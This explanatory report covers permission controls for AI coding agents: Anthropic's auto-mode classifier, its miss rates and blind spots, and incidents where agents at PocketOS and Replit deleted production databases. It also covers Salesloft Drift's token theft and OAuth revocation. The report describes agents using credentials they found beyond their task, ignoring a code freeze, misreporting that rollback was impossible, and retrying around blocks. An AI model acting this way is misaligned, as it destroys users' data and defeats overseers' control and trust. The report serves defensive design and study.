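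A log of approvals is a poor basis for extending an agent's access. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, so software shouldn't infer that the user wants the same decision next time.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that decides whether a proposed action may run.

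1. The software applies the developer's and administrator's rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule (for running the project's tests, say) lets it through. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code and restores them when the session leaves the mode.
2. Most file reads, and edits inside the project, go ahead. The developer can inspect the edits later through version control.
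3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier's first stage, which gives a quick yes or no. Anthropic tuned it to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage objects, the second stage examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. If the second stage also objects, the action doesn't run. The agent receives the reason, with an instruction to find a safer method and not to work around the block.

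The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. Adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%.

The classifier checks whether the user authorised the action, which is stricter than checking whether it serves the user's goal. In one case from Anthropic, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode is designed to block this because the user may have meant only the branches on her own machine, and the deletion is irreversible. The classifier can allow an action if she names it and its target, for example by asking the agent to overwrite the history of a particular branch.

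The classifier makes that decision using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action. Leaving out the results keeps instructions planted in a web page or file from reaching the classifier directly. However, the classifier may not be able to determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. A separate check scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

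Auto mode also strengthens the typed instruction "stop pushing code", which the office agent's manager had to rely on the model to follow. The classifier treats this instruction as a reason to block pushes until the user lifts it, even if the agent concludes that the condition for pushing has been met. But the classifier rereads the instruction from the session's transcript each time, so compression can still remove the instruction and its protection. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to add a deny rule.

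When the agent delegates work to a helper agent, the classifier reviews the task at the start, each action the helper takes, and the final report. It can block a dangerous task before the helper begins. A suspicious report still reaches the main agent, but with a warning, because the helper has already acted by then.

### Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session

A single block doesn't interrupt the developer's work, because the agent usually finds another method. But if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the developer to decide. Users can't change either number.

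Auto mode pauses automatically after repeated blocks, so nobody has to notice a problem first. The agent can no longer run commands without asking, but it keeps its access to files, tools and credentials. Auto mode resumes as soon as the developer approves the action in the prompt, and nobody has to review or explain the earlier blocks. A developer in the habit of clicking "approve" could restore the agent's freedom without thinking, although a prompt that appears only after repeated blocks may get more attention than frequent prompts would.

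Counting blocks is useful because an agent may try several routes to the same result. Suppose the classifier misses a dangerous action with probability 0.17, the rate in one of Anthropic's tests, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is then 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%, for three attempts and about 84% for ten. The real chances are probably lower because attempts resemble one another, but a limit on consecutive attempts still reduces the risk, even if the classifier is no better at judging each one.

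The rule can also take effect when the agent isn't at fault. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the systems at the user's company. It may treat the company's own storage as an outside destination, for instance. Repeated blocks are therefore weak grounds for a harsh penalty, and returning to prompts is a mild one. The count covers only one session, so an agent that reached the limit yesterday can start today in auto mode.

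The rule has less effect when nobody is there to answer prompts. At launch, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached either limit. According to its current documentation, such a run now continues unless its operator has set up another way to answer prompts. The agent can't take the blocked action, but it can keep proposing others. This prevents a misconfigured storage address from ending an overnight run, but it also lets a compromised agent continue trying.

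### What administrators can control

A company's administrator can choose the mode in which sessions start, or remove auto mode and bypass mode. By default, the classifier trusts only the project's folder and the remote repositories already linked to it. To reduce wrongful blocks, the administrator can give the classifier a plain-language description of the company's trusted code repositories, internal websites and storage.

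The administrator can also write three lists of rules for the classifier. A "hard deny" rule blocks an action whatever the user says. A "soft deny" rule blocks an action unless the user asks for that exact action or an entry on the "allow" list makes an exception. Developers can add entries but can't delete the administrator's. Anthropic points out that a developer's allow entry can override the administrator's soft deny rule, so an administrator who wants a firm prohibition has to use a hard deny rule or an ordinary deny rule, which takes effect before the classifier runs.

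Some of these settings are easy to get wrong. An administrator who replaces a list without including a marker for the default entries discards all the built-in rules on that list. Doing this to the soft-denial list removes the blocks on releasing software to production and overwriting a repository's history. Rules that require human approval match the text of a command, so a rule for commands beginning with "git push" misses a push with an option between "git" and "push".

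Changes to centrally managed settings reach each computer when Claude Code next starts or makes its hourly check, according to Anthropic. If the administrator has disabled auto mode, a running session then leaves it, whereas sessions in older versions stayed in auto mode until they ended. An hour is much shorter than the 24 hours Google allows for some access changes, but an administrator who suspects a compromise would still do better to revoke the agent's credentials at the services it uses.

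### The 1,053-person experiment

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of the classifier with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the prompt's text had changed.

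Of the 1,053 commands, the testers refused 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate the full breakdown of their decisions.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier let through, they would have caught six more commands, raising the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. They refused only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, which suggests that those commands also looked harmless to people. A second check by similar reviewers using similar prompts would therefore have caught very few additional commands.

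Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. After 50 or more prompts, the rate was about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings. But fatigue can't be the main explanation for the low overall score, because even testers early in a session approved about five of every six dangerous commands. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared about a codebase that wasn't theirs.

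That second possibility limits what the experiment shows about ordinary work. A paid tester in a practice environment loses nothing if the agent deletes a database. A developer working on her own company's systems has more reason to check carefully, and she knows which server is important. Anthropic doesn't report how people responsible for the code would have done.

The comparison also leaves out the share of harmless commands that the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. Without that share, the 89% means little, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% from March suggests that the share is small, though Anthropic measured it on its own employees' work and with an earlier version of the classifier. Anthropic was also testing its own product, a week before making auto mode the default on several plans. Small choices in the test's design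 can't explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but an independent team could have picked commands that were harder for the classifier.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic examined sessions of ordinary Claude Code use from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

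This avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but the percentages describe only flagged sessions. Suppose that 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto-mode sessions each included 63 with serious unrequested harm, and that the monitoring flagged all of these harmful sessions. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or their share of all sessions, so readers can't rule this out.

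Users also chose their own modes. Auto mode was still a preview for most of that period, and those who tried it may have been more skilled or used it for safer tasks. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Still, the field data agree with the experiment, and the two have different weaknesses. This makes it more plausible that auto mode is safer than manual approval as people typically use it, though how much safer remains uncertain.

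Anthropic's March test used 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, which are harder to catch than clearly dangerous commands. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set is also skewed towards actions that somebody noticed, because Anthropic collected it from cases where an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it.

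In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had said to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The first stage alone missed only 6.6%, so the reasoning that removes wrongful blocks also leads the classifier to approve some actions it should block. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions after deliberately ambiguous requests. Vague consent therefore seems to be a general weakness of such systems.

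Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. A company can combine auto mode with personal review by adding a few ask rules for such changes, which leaves few enough prompts that people might read them.

Outside firms have also tested the classifier at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and recommended improvements. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public, the share of all the attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The miss rate also fell on a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

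A test by Trajectory Labs shows less about auto mode, though its result sounds more impressive. With auto mode on, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newer models. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks bypassed and no added safeguards, so the models resisted almost all of the attacks without the classifier's help.

All of these tests score decisions about individual actions. A series of steps that each look acceptable could still produce a result the user never wanted, which is one reason OpenAI monitors whole sessions of its own agents.

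### How users extend trust

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how developers' supervision changes as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns (the work between one user message and the next), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

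Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something needs correcting. This is encouraging because Lee and See warn that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, and a user who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

Users' reasons for interrupting make the interruptions weaker evidence of safety. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who watch for these problems are supervising the quality and pace of the work and could still overlook a command that copies a password to the wrong place. An interruption also has to come before the damage, which is hard if a deletion takes a second. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced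 users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The rise in automatic approval doesn't show that trust is calibrated either, because the study doesn't compare it with the agent's reliability on the same users' tasks. Anthropic has a partial comparison for its own staff. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with trust following performance, but a task can succeed even if the agent took a dangerous shortcut. Among ordinary users, automatic approval may also have risen because developers who had a bad experience left well before their 750th session.

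With full automatic approval, a developer also trusts every command equally. A developer whose trust was specific to each function, in Lee and See's sense, would let tests run without a prompt but keep the prompt for database changes. Claude Code's rules make this possible, but someone has to write them, and many of the rules users had written by June 2026 were broad enough to allow any code to run.

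When Anthropic collected the February data, sessions started in manual mode, so developers got fewer prompts only if they chose to. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise sessions still started in manual mode in September, but Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except for organisations that use its settings for US health-privacy law. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week on Pro, Max and Team plans. If a new study found that more sessions ran without manual approval, the increase couldn't be taken as a sign of growing trust, because developers who have never opened the settings now start in auto mode.

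## The deletion of PocketOS's database

Claude Code's permission modes limit what an agent may attempt from a developer's machine, but they can't undo a command once an outside service has carried it out. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database with one command to Railway, a company that hosts software and databases. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking, and the database held their live data. The agent was supposed to be working in staging, a separate test environment.

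### Two accounts of the deletion

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, it tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database. To do so, it looked for an API token, a credential that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

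The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. When he published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway gave its version in Abdelwahab's blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that Railway immediately deleted the volume, but the two accounts differ on tokens and backups.

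| Question | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could PocketOS have made a narrower token? | No, every token has full authority | Yes, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious |
| What happened to the backups? | The command deleted them | They looked unavailable, and Railway keeps other copies offsite |
| Could anyone recover the data? | Railway had no answer after 30 hours | Railway recovered it |

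Crane wrote before the recovery, which explains part of the difference. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reports that he later confirmed the data had been recovered. He had good reason to fear it was gone, because Railway's documentation described deletion through the API, its interface for programs, as permanent. A Railway employee repeated this in *Postgress volume lost*, a forum thread about a volume that another customer had lost eleven days before PocketOS did. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard, though, had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

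### What the token allowed

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. But it was an account-level token, the broadest kind Railway issues, and also permitted the command "volumeDelete" on every volume in the account. The agent's row in the access matrix was meant to cover staging, but the token extended it to production.

Railway says it also offers tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. With a token limited to staging, the agent couldn't have deleted the production volume. But PocketOS may not have been able to use one, because the domains it wanted to manage may well have belonged to its production services. A token limited to production would have kept the agent out of staging but might still have let it delete the live database. Crane therefore asks for tokens that an operator can also limit by operation, so that a token for managing domains can't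 delete storage.

Narrower tokens don't help if the agent can find a broader one. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents database accounts with restricted rights and planted an administrator's password in one of the tables. The agent read the password in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24 of those, mostly after the database had refused a change that the task required. These agents ran on small open models, so the rate may be quite different for Claude Opus 4.6.

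Railway now recommends that agents connect through a service that issues short-lived tokens and stores none on disk. The user chooses which projects the agent can reach. An agent connected this way could still misuse the tools it has or find an old token in another file, so Abdelwahab's claim that it can't go rogue is too strong.

### Replit's deletion in July 2025

Nine months earlier, an agent from Replit, which sells software-building tools, had deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). Neither instruction removed the agent's write access to the production database while it worked on development.

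Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so an agent that ignores an instruction during development damages only test data. According to Fortune (2025), Replit also improved its system for restoring earlier versions and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan.

Lemkin's agent could reach production during its normal work. PocketOS already had separate environments, but a single token worked in both. Separate databases therefore protect production only if the credentials are separate too.

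### What the agents wrote afterwards

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it gave an answer that he calls a confession and presents as the agent's testimony. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had violated every principle it had been given. A language model generates such an answer from the conversation so far, which by then included the deletion, the rules against it and an unhappy user's question. A list of broken rules is a likely reply to that conversation, whatever produced the original command.

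Parts of the agent's "confession" can be checked. Railway confirms the command, and Crane says that the quoted rules are consistent with Cursor's instructions and his own project's. Nothing comparable supports the claim that the agent mistook the volume for a staging one, so the "confession" shouldn't count as evidence of why it acted. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, called the agent's explanation revealing and the incident an access control failure. He is right about access control, but that is clear from the token and Railway's API without the agent's explanation.

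The Replit agent made a more serious error when it told Lemkin that returning to an earlier version was impossible. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he reported that the rollback had worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could still recover.

Kaya and colleagues measured how often agents account for the damage they cause. In at least 20% of the 739 trials with damage, the agent left no usable account, usually because it ran out of turns before writing a report. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents missed or denied the change. Most reports mentioned something that had changed, but this doesn't show that agents can explain why they acted. The researchers advise operators to compare the database before and after the incident instead of relying on the agent's report.

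### Nine seconds against ten minutes

Revoking the token couldn't have saved the volume, because the agent deleted it with a single request that Railway executed immediately. PocketOS still had a reason to revoke the token afterwards, since the agent could have used it to delete other volumes.

Crane says he publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. That is fast for a person, who has to notice that something is wrong, work out what happened and find somebody who can help, but the deletion took only nine seconds.

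With an approval prompt, a developer at the screen would have had time to intervene, but perhaps not enough information. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits and did not contain the word "production". A developer who believed the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it.

Stopping an agent partway is more useful when it deletes things one at a time. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that in September 2026 an agent running in Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady pace, a user who stopped it after 50 seconds would have saved about half. PocketOS's deletion could not be stopped partway, so the only effective controls were those in place before the request or those that made its effect reversible.

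### Making a deletion recoverable

After the incident, Railway changed its API to match the dashboard. A request to delete a volume now schedules the deletion for 48 hours later, and the customer can cancel it before then. Railway also delays deleting the backups. If the same thing happened today, PocketOS could cancel the deletion and revoke the token in either order, and the ten minutes before Crane raised the alarm would result in an outage but no data loss.

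The length of the delay matters. ClickHouse, a database system that Kaya and colleagues tested, keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds (eight minutes) by default. Their recovery tests ran seconds after each mistake and restored the dropped tables, but someone who took the full ten minutes would have been too late. Even 48 hours can be too short. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon and nobody looks for it until Monday, it will already have been permanently deleted.

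An agent may also be able to skip the delay. ClickHouse has an option that drops a table immediately, so an operator who relies on the undo period has to prevent the agent from using that option.

Customers also need to know how to use the undo function. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a Railway customer describes accidentally deleting a development volume in the summer of 2026. The customer reattached the volume to a service, but it remained scheduled for deletion and its files were still inaccessible. This may have been a user's mistake, but it is better to discover such problems in a rehearsal.

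Backups protect against mistakes that nobody notices within the delay, as long as the agent can't delete the backups too. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, agents with the databases' standard, mostly unrestricted access caused permanent losses in 392 trials. In 215 of these, the only protected data lost was a backup copy of the orders table, stored next to the original. Most of those agents had been told to remove everything not on a list, and the list didn't mention the backup. The others were freeing disk space.

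*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), an analysis of losses involving AI, recommends keeping backups in a separate account, in a separate region, or as snapshots that nobody can change. For PocketOS, a separate account would have been safer than a separate region, because an account-level token might have reached backups in any region. The token evidently could not reach Railway's offsite copies. At another company, in July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 confused production with a test environment, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

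Recovering old data can destroy newer data. By the time Railway recovered the database, PocketOS had put its three-month-old backup into use and rental firms were working again, so they had probably entered new bookings. Overwriting the database in use with Friday's would have erased those bookings. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this problem on text files. Restoring a saved copy erased a colleague's later edit every time, while merging the versions kept it if the two edits were in different paragraphs. Railway doesn't explain how PocketOS's two databases were combined.

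### Stricter approval for riskier writes

Waghmare and Sufi propose that an agent should need more approval as its actions get harder to undo. It may make a change on its own if it can restore the previous state exactly. If recovery depends on another person or an outside process, it must ask each time, and it may never take an irreversible action on its own. Under this scheme, the old "volumeDelete" would have required at least approval, because only Railway could bring the data back.

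Sorting actions into these classes is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI assistance. When Sufi later rated 148 of them, also with AI assistance, he agreed with the draft label for only 75, and most of the ratings that differed were stricter. An operator that adopts such labels would need to test whether recovery works in its own systems.

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement at Microsoft for agents that help run data-centre networks, where a bad change to a network device could cause an outage for millions of people.

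| Operation | Authorization needed | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and diagnosis | ordinary permission, with no time limit | read directly |
| Changing a configuration | elevated permission for at most eight hours | pass the change to a playbook |
| Writing to production | approval by several people for a single operation | nothing, not even request approval |

A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. The agent can identify a problem and choose a suitable playbook, but it can't invent a new change and carry it out. Malik and colleagues don't let agents start the approval process, however reliable they have been, so an agent can't earn permission to make high-risk writes.

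Microsoft reports that its own system had no unauthorized writes in eight months and blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. These figures exclude undetected attempts and don't show whether the authorized changes were good. An agent could choose the wrong playbook and make a damaging change that still counted as authorized.

A similar system wouldn't necessarily have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database. One of the paper's example rules refuses a write if the environment's name begins with "prod", but the command to Railway contained only the volume's ID, so Railway would have had to look up which environment the volume belonged to. It would also have had to apply the rule to every caller, since a request from an agent using a token it found looks the same as one from an ordinary script. Software from Prisma, which makes database tools, refuses the most destructive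 commands from agents until a human consents, but only if it recognises that the caller is an agent.

Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or e-mail. An agent can type a name, so a message to somebody's phone would be safer. Requiring several people to approve would be safer still, but a small company like PocketOS may not have a second qualified person available on a Friday afternoon. For deletions, the 48-hour delay probably suits such a company better, because it doesn't depend on anyone judging the request correctly in advance. The delay wouldn't help if an agent sent the rental firms' customer records to a stranger. Waghmare and Sufi class disclosure as irreversible, so a person has to approve it before it happens.

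## The revocation of Salesloft Drift's access in August 2025

In August 2025, attackers stole tokens that companies had given to Drift, a website chatbot from the sales-software company Salesloft. The companies had granted this access deliberately, whereas the agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found. Many businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, and anyone with the connection's tokens could read those records. The attackers used the tokens with their own software rather than through Drift, so better instructions or an approval prompt for the agent would not have stopped them.

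### How the attackers used the tokens

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025. They downloaded code and added a guest user. They then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for Drift customers' connections. Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to investigate, but its summary of Mandiant's findings doesn't cover how the attackers first got into the GitHub account.

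From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers exported data from Salesforce. Google's threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* how the attackers counted a company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then ran queries to extract the records. Afterwards, the attackers searched the data for passwords and for keys to other systems, such as Amazon's cloud. The researchers think these credentials were the main target.

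Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In a later article, The Hacker News counted 22 companies that had confirmed they were affected. The larger figure may include organisations that lost nothing, and the smaller one leaves out any that were affected but did not say so.

The stolen tokens worked from any internet address. Larsen and colleagues link 20 addresses to the attack, 18 of which belonged to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Salesloft says that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of addresses. If a customer had set Salesforce to accept the Drift connection only from those addresses, the stolen tokens would not have worked through Tor.

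### Two rounds of revocation

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–18 August 2025 | Attackers export data from Salesforce |
| 9 August | Attackers read e-mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens for Salesforce; Salesforce removes Drift from its app store |
| 28 August | Salesforce blocks Drift, then all other Salesloft products; Google revokes Drift's e-mail tokens |
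| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce reconnects Salesloft's other products |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back online |

Salesloft and Salesforce each say they detected the problem. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) mentions "unusual activity" but doesn't say what revealed the attack. The revocation on 20 August came 12 days after the first known export and two days after the last. It prevented further use of those tokens, but the attackers may already have had most of the data they wanted.

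In its first notice, Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect Drift by reauthorising it in Salesforce. This was premature, because Salesloft was still investigating. Mandiant later dated the end of the intrusion to 5 September, when Drift went offline. Any customer who reconnected before 28 August may therefore have put a new token into a system that the attackers could still enter. Neither Salesloft nor Google reports that the attackers stole any of the new tokens.

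Salesloft at first believed that the attack affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google's researchers confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August. Google revoked these tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Google Workspace 19 days after the attackers had used them. It told Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

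The same day, Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main sales platform as a precaution, although Salesloft had found no malicious activity there. Customers could still send e-mails and make calls from the platform, but changes to records no longer synced between the two systems. Salesloft's own AI agents kept working with the data they had received before the disconnection.

Salesforce waited for Mandiant to validate Salesloft's fixes before reconnecting the main platform. Mandiant also verified that the platform and Drift were technically separate, which supported reconnecting the platform without Drift. Salesloft was paying Mandiant, so the audit wasn't fully independent, but requiring it was much stricter than the condition on 20 August, when an administrator only had to log in again.

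Customers then had to wait a little longer because each system had kept changing its own records during the ten days they were disconnected. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) says its staff had to help each customer reconcile the data before the two systems could synchronise again. PocketOS had a similar problem with its two databases.

Drift returned more gradually. Salesloft brought back the chat and reporting functions first, then enabled connections to other companies' software one at a time. By then it had replaced credentials, improved its logs and reduced internal privileges. Mandiant's work also ended the use of personal access tokens for GitHub, which the attackers had used to look for secrets. In March 2026 Salesloft announced that it would gradually retire Drift. Salesforce had kept Drift disconnected "until further notice", and had not announced a reconnection when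 it closed its advisory in June 2026.

### How OAuth grants and revokes access

Drift's connection to Salesforce used OAuth, the protocol that Google also uses for agents' access to Workspace. OAuth separates the server that issues tokens, called the authorization server, from the service that holds the data, though one company may run both. A connection like Drift's works as follows:

1. **Grant.** An administrator clicks "Connect Account" in Drift's settings, logs in to Salesforce and authorises the connection. Drift doesn't need her password.
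2. **Access token.** The authorization server gives Drift an access token, which Drift presents whenever it requests data. The token normally expires after a fixed time.
3. **Refresh token.** Drift also receives a refresh token. When the access token expires, Drift sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token. The administrator doesn't have to log in again.
4. **Revocation.** To end the connection, Drift asks the authorization server to cancel a token.

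The attackers had stolen both access tokens and refresh tokens. Short-lived access tokens would not have stopped them for long, because they could have used a refresh token to get new ones until someone revoked it.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), also known as RFC 7009, defines the standard request for revoking a token. The app sends the token and proof of its identity to the authorization server over an encrypted connection. The server checks that it issued the token to that app, then cancels the token.

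Revoking the refresh token, or the whole grant if the service allows it, is a safer way to end a connection than revoking an access token. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends support for revoking access tokens. A server that supports both should cancel every access token from the same grant when the app revokes a refresh token. If the app revokes only an access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and the app could then use it to get another access token.

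The server's reply can also be misleading. It reports success even if the token it received was already invalid, since there is nothing left to cancel. An administrator whose script sends a mistyped token would therefore get the same reply as for the correct one. The only way to be sure is to try the old token and see whether the service refuses it.

Lodderstedt and colleagues designed this request for tidying up, for example when a user logs out or uninstalls an app, and say it isn't generally meant as a defence against theft. The request has to come from the app, which is a problem when attackers have broken into the app's own systems. But the authorization server can also cancel tokens without such a request, and so can the person who granted access. In Drift's case, Salesloft replaced the keys it managed centrally for OAuth connections, and says this invalidated all the affected tokens.

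The revocation had no effect on customers who had connected Drift through API keys, the fixed passwords that also bypass Microsoft's Entra. Salesloft could only advise them to revoke each key at the service that had issued it.

### Fifty more minutes

Suppose an authorization server issues a 60-minute access token at 10:00 and an administrator revokes the grant at 10:10. The agent's next attempt to refresh will fail. But a receiving service that never checks back, like the document store in the Entra example, will accept the token until 11:00, which is another 50 minutes. In general, a token with lifetime *L* that is *a* minutes old at the time of revocation can keep working for

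*L* − *a* minutes.

If revocation is equally likely at any point in the token's life, the average delay is *L*/2, or 30 minutes here, and the worst case is the full hour. (Work that the agent has already queued or delegated may continue for longer still.)

The simplest improvement is to shorten the token's life. With 10-minute tokens, the delay could never exceed 10 minutes, and the receiving service wouldn't need new software. But the agent would have to refresh its token about six times an hour, and a 15-minute outage at the authorization server would interrupt its work.

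The table compares this with two methods that tell the receiving service about the revocation.

| Method | Longest delay after revocation | What the receiving service has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, no further check | 60 minutes (50 in the example) | check that the token is genuine and unexpired |
| 10-minute token, no further check | 10 minutes | the same |
| Introspection on every request | almost none | query the authorization server each time |
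| Introspection, with answers reused for five minutes | about five minutes | query the server and discard old answers |
| Shared signal | time to deliver and process the message | subscribe to messages, verify them and end the right access |

### Checking a token with its issuer

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines how the receiving service can check whether a token is still active by sending it to the authorization server. The server's reply can also include the token's scope, the app that received it and the person who authorised it. If the service checks the token on every request, it will refuse the first request that arrives after 10:10.

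The service needs permission to query the authorization server and must wait for a reply before serving each request. It also needs a rule for when no reply comes. If it refuses the request, an outage at one company stops work at another, but if it accepts, a thief may get in. Many services would want to save time by remembering each reply for a few minutes, but revoked access could then continue for those minutes.

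### Telling the service about a revocation

One company can use shared security signals to notify another of a revocation, much as Entra notifies participating services. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) specifies the messages and covers both human and "robotic" users. In the example, the authorization server would send a "session revoked" message shortly after 10:10, and the receiving service would then refuse the agent's token. The service doesn't have to query anyone while the token is valid, so ordinary requests stay fast. The message can include the exact time of the revocation, so the service can find any requests it served between then and the message's arrival.

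But the receiving service has more to build. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0*, a draft by Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber (2026), lists the minimum. The service has to open a stream of messages from the sender and either accept them as they arrive or collect them at intervals. Collecting them once a minute can lengthen the delay by up to a minute. The service also has to obtain the sender's signing keys, so that an attacker can't shut down accounts with forged messages. Finally, it has to recognise the account that a message refers to, by e-mail address or by an identifier from the issuer.

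After that, the service still has to find the affected tokens and stop accepting them, which may be difficult when the tokens belong to agents. If a message gives only an employee's e-mail address, the service needs a record of which agents' tokens depend on her account. Without that record, it may log her out but leave the agents connected.

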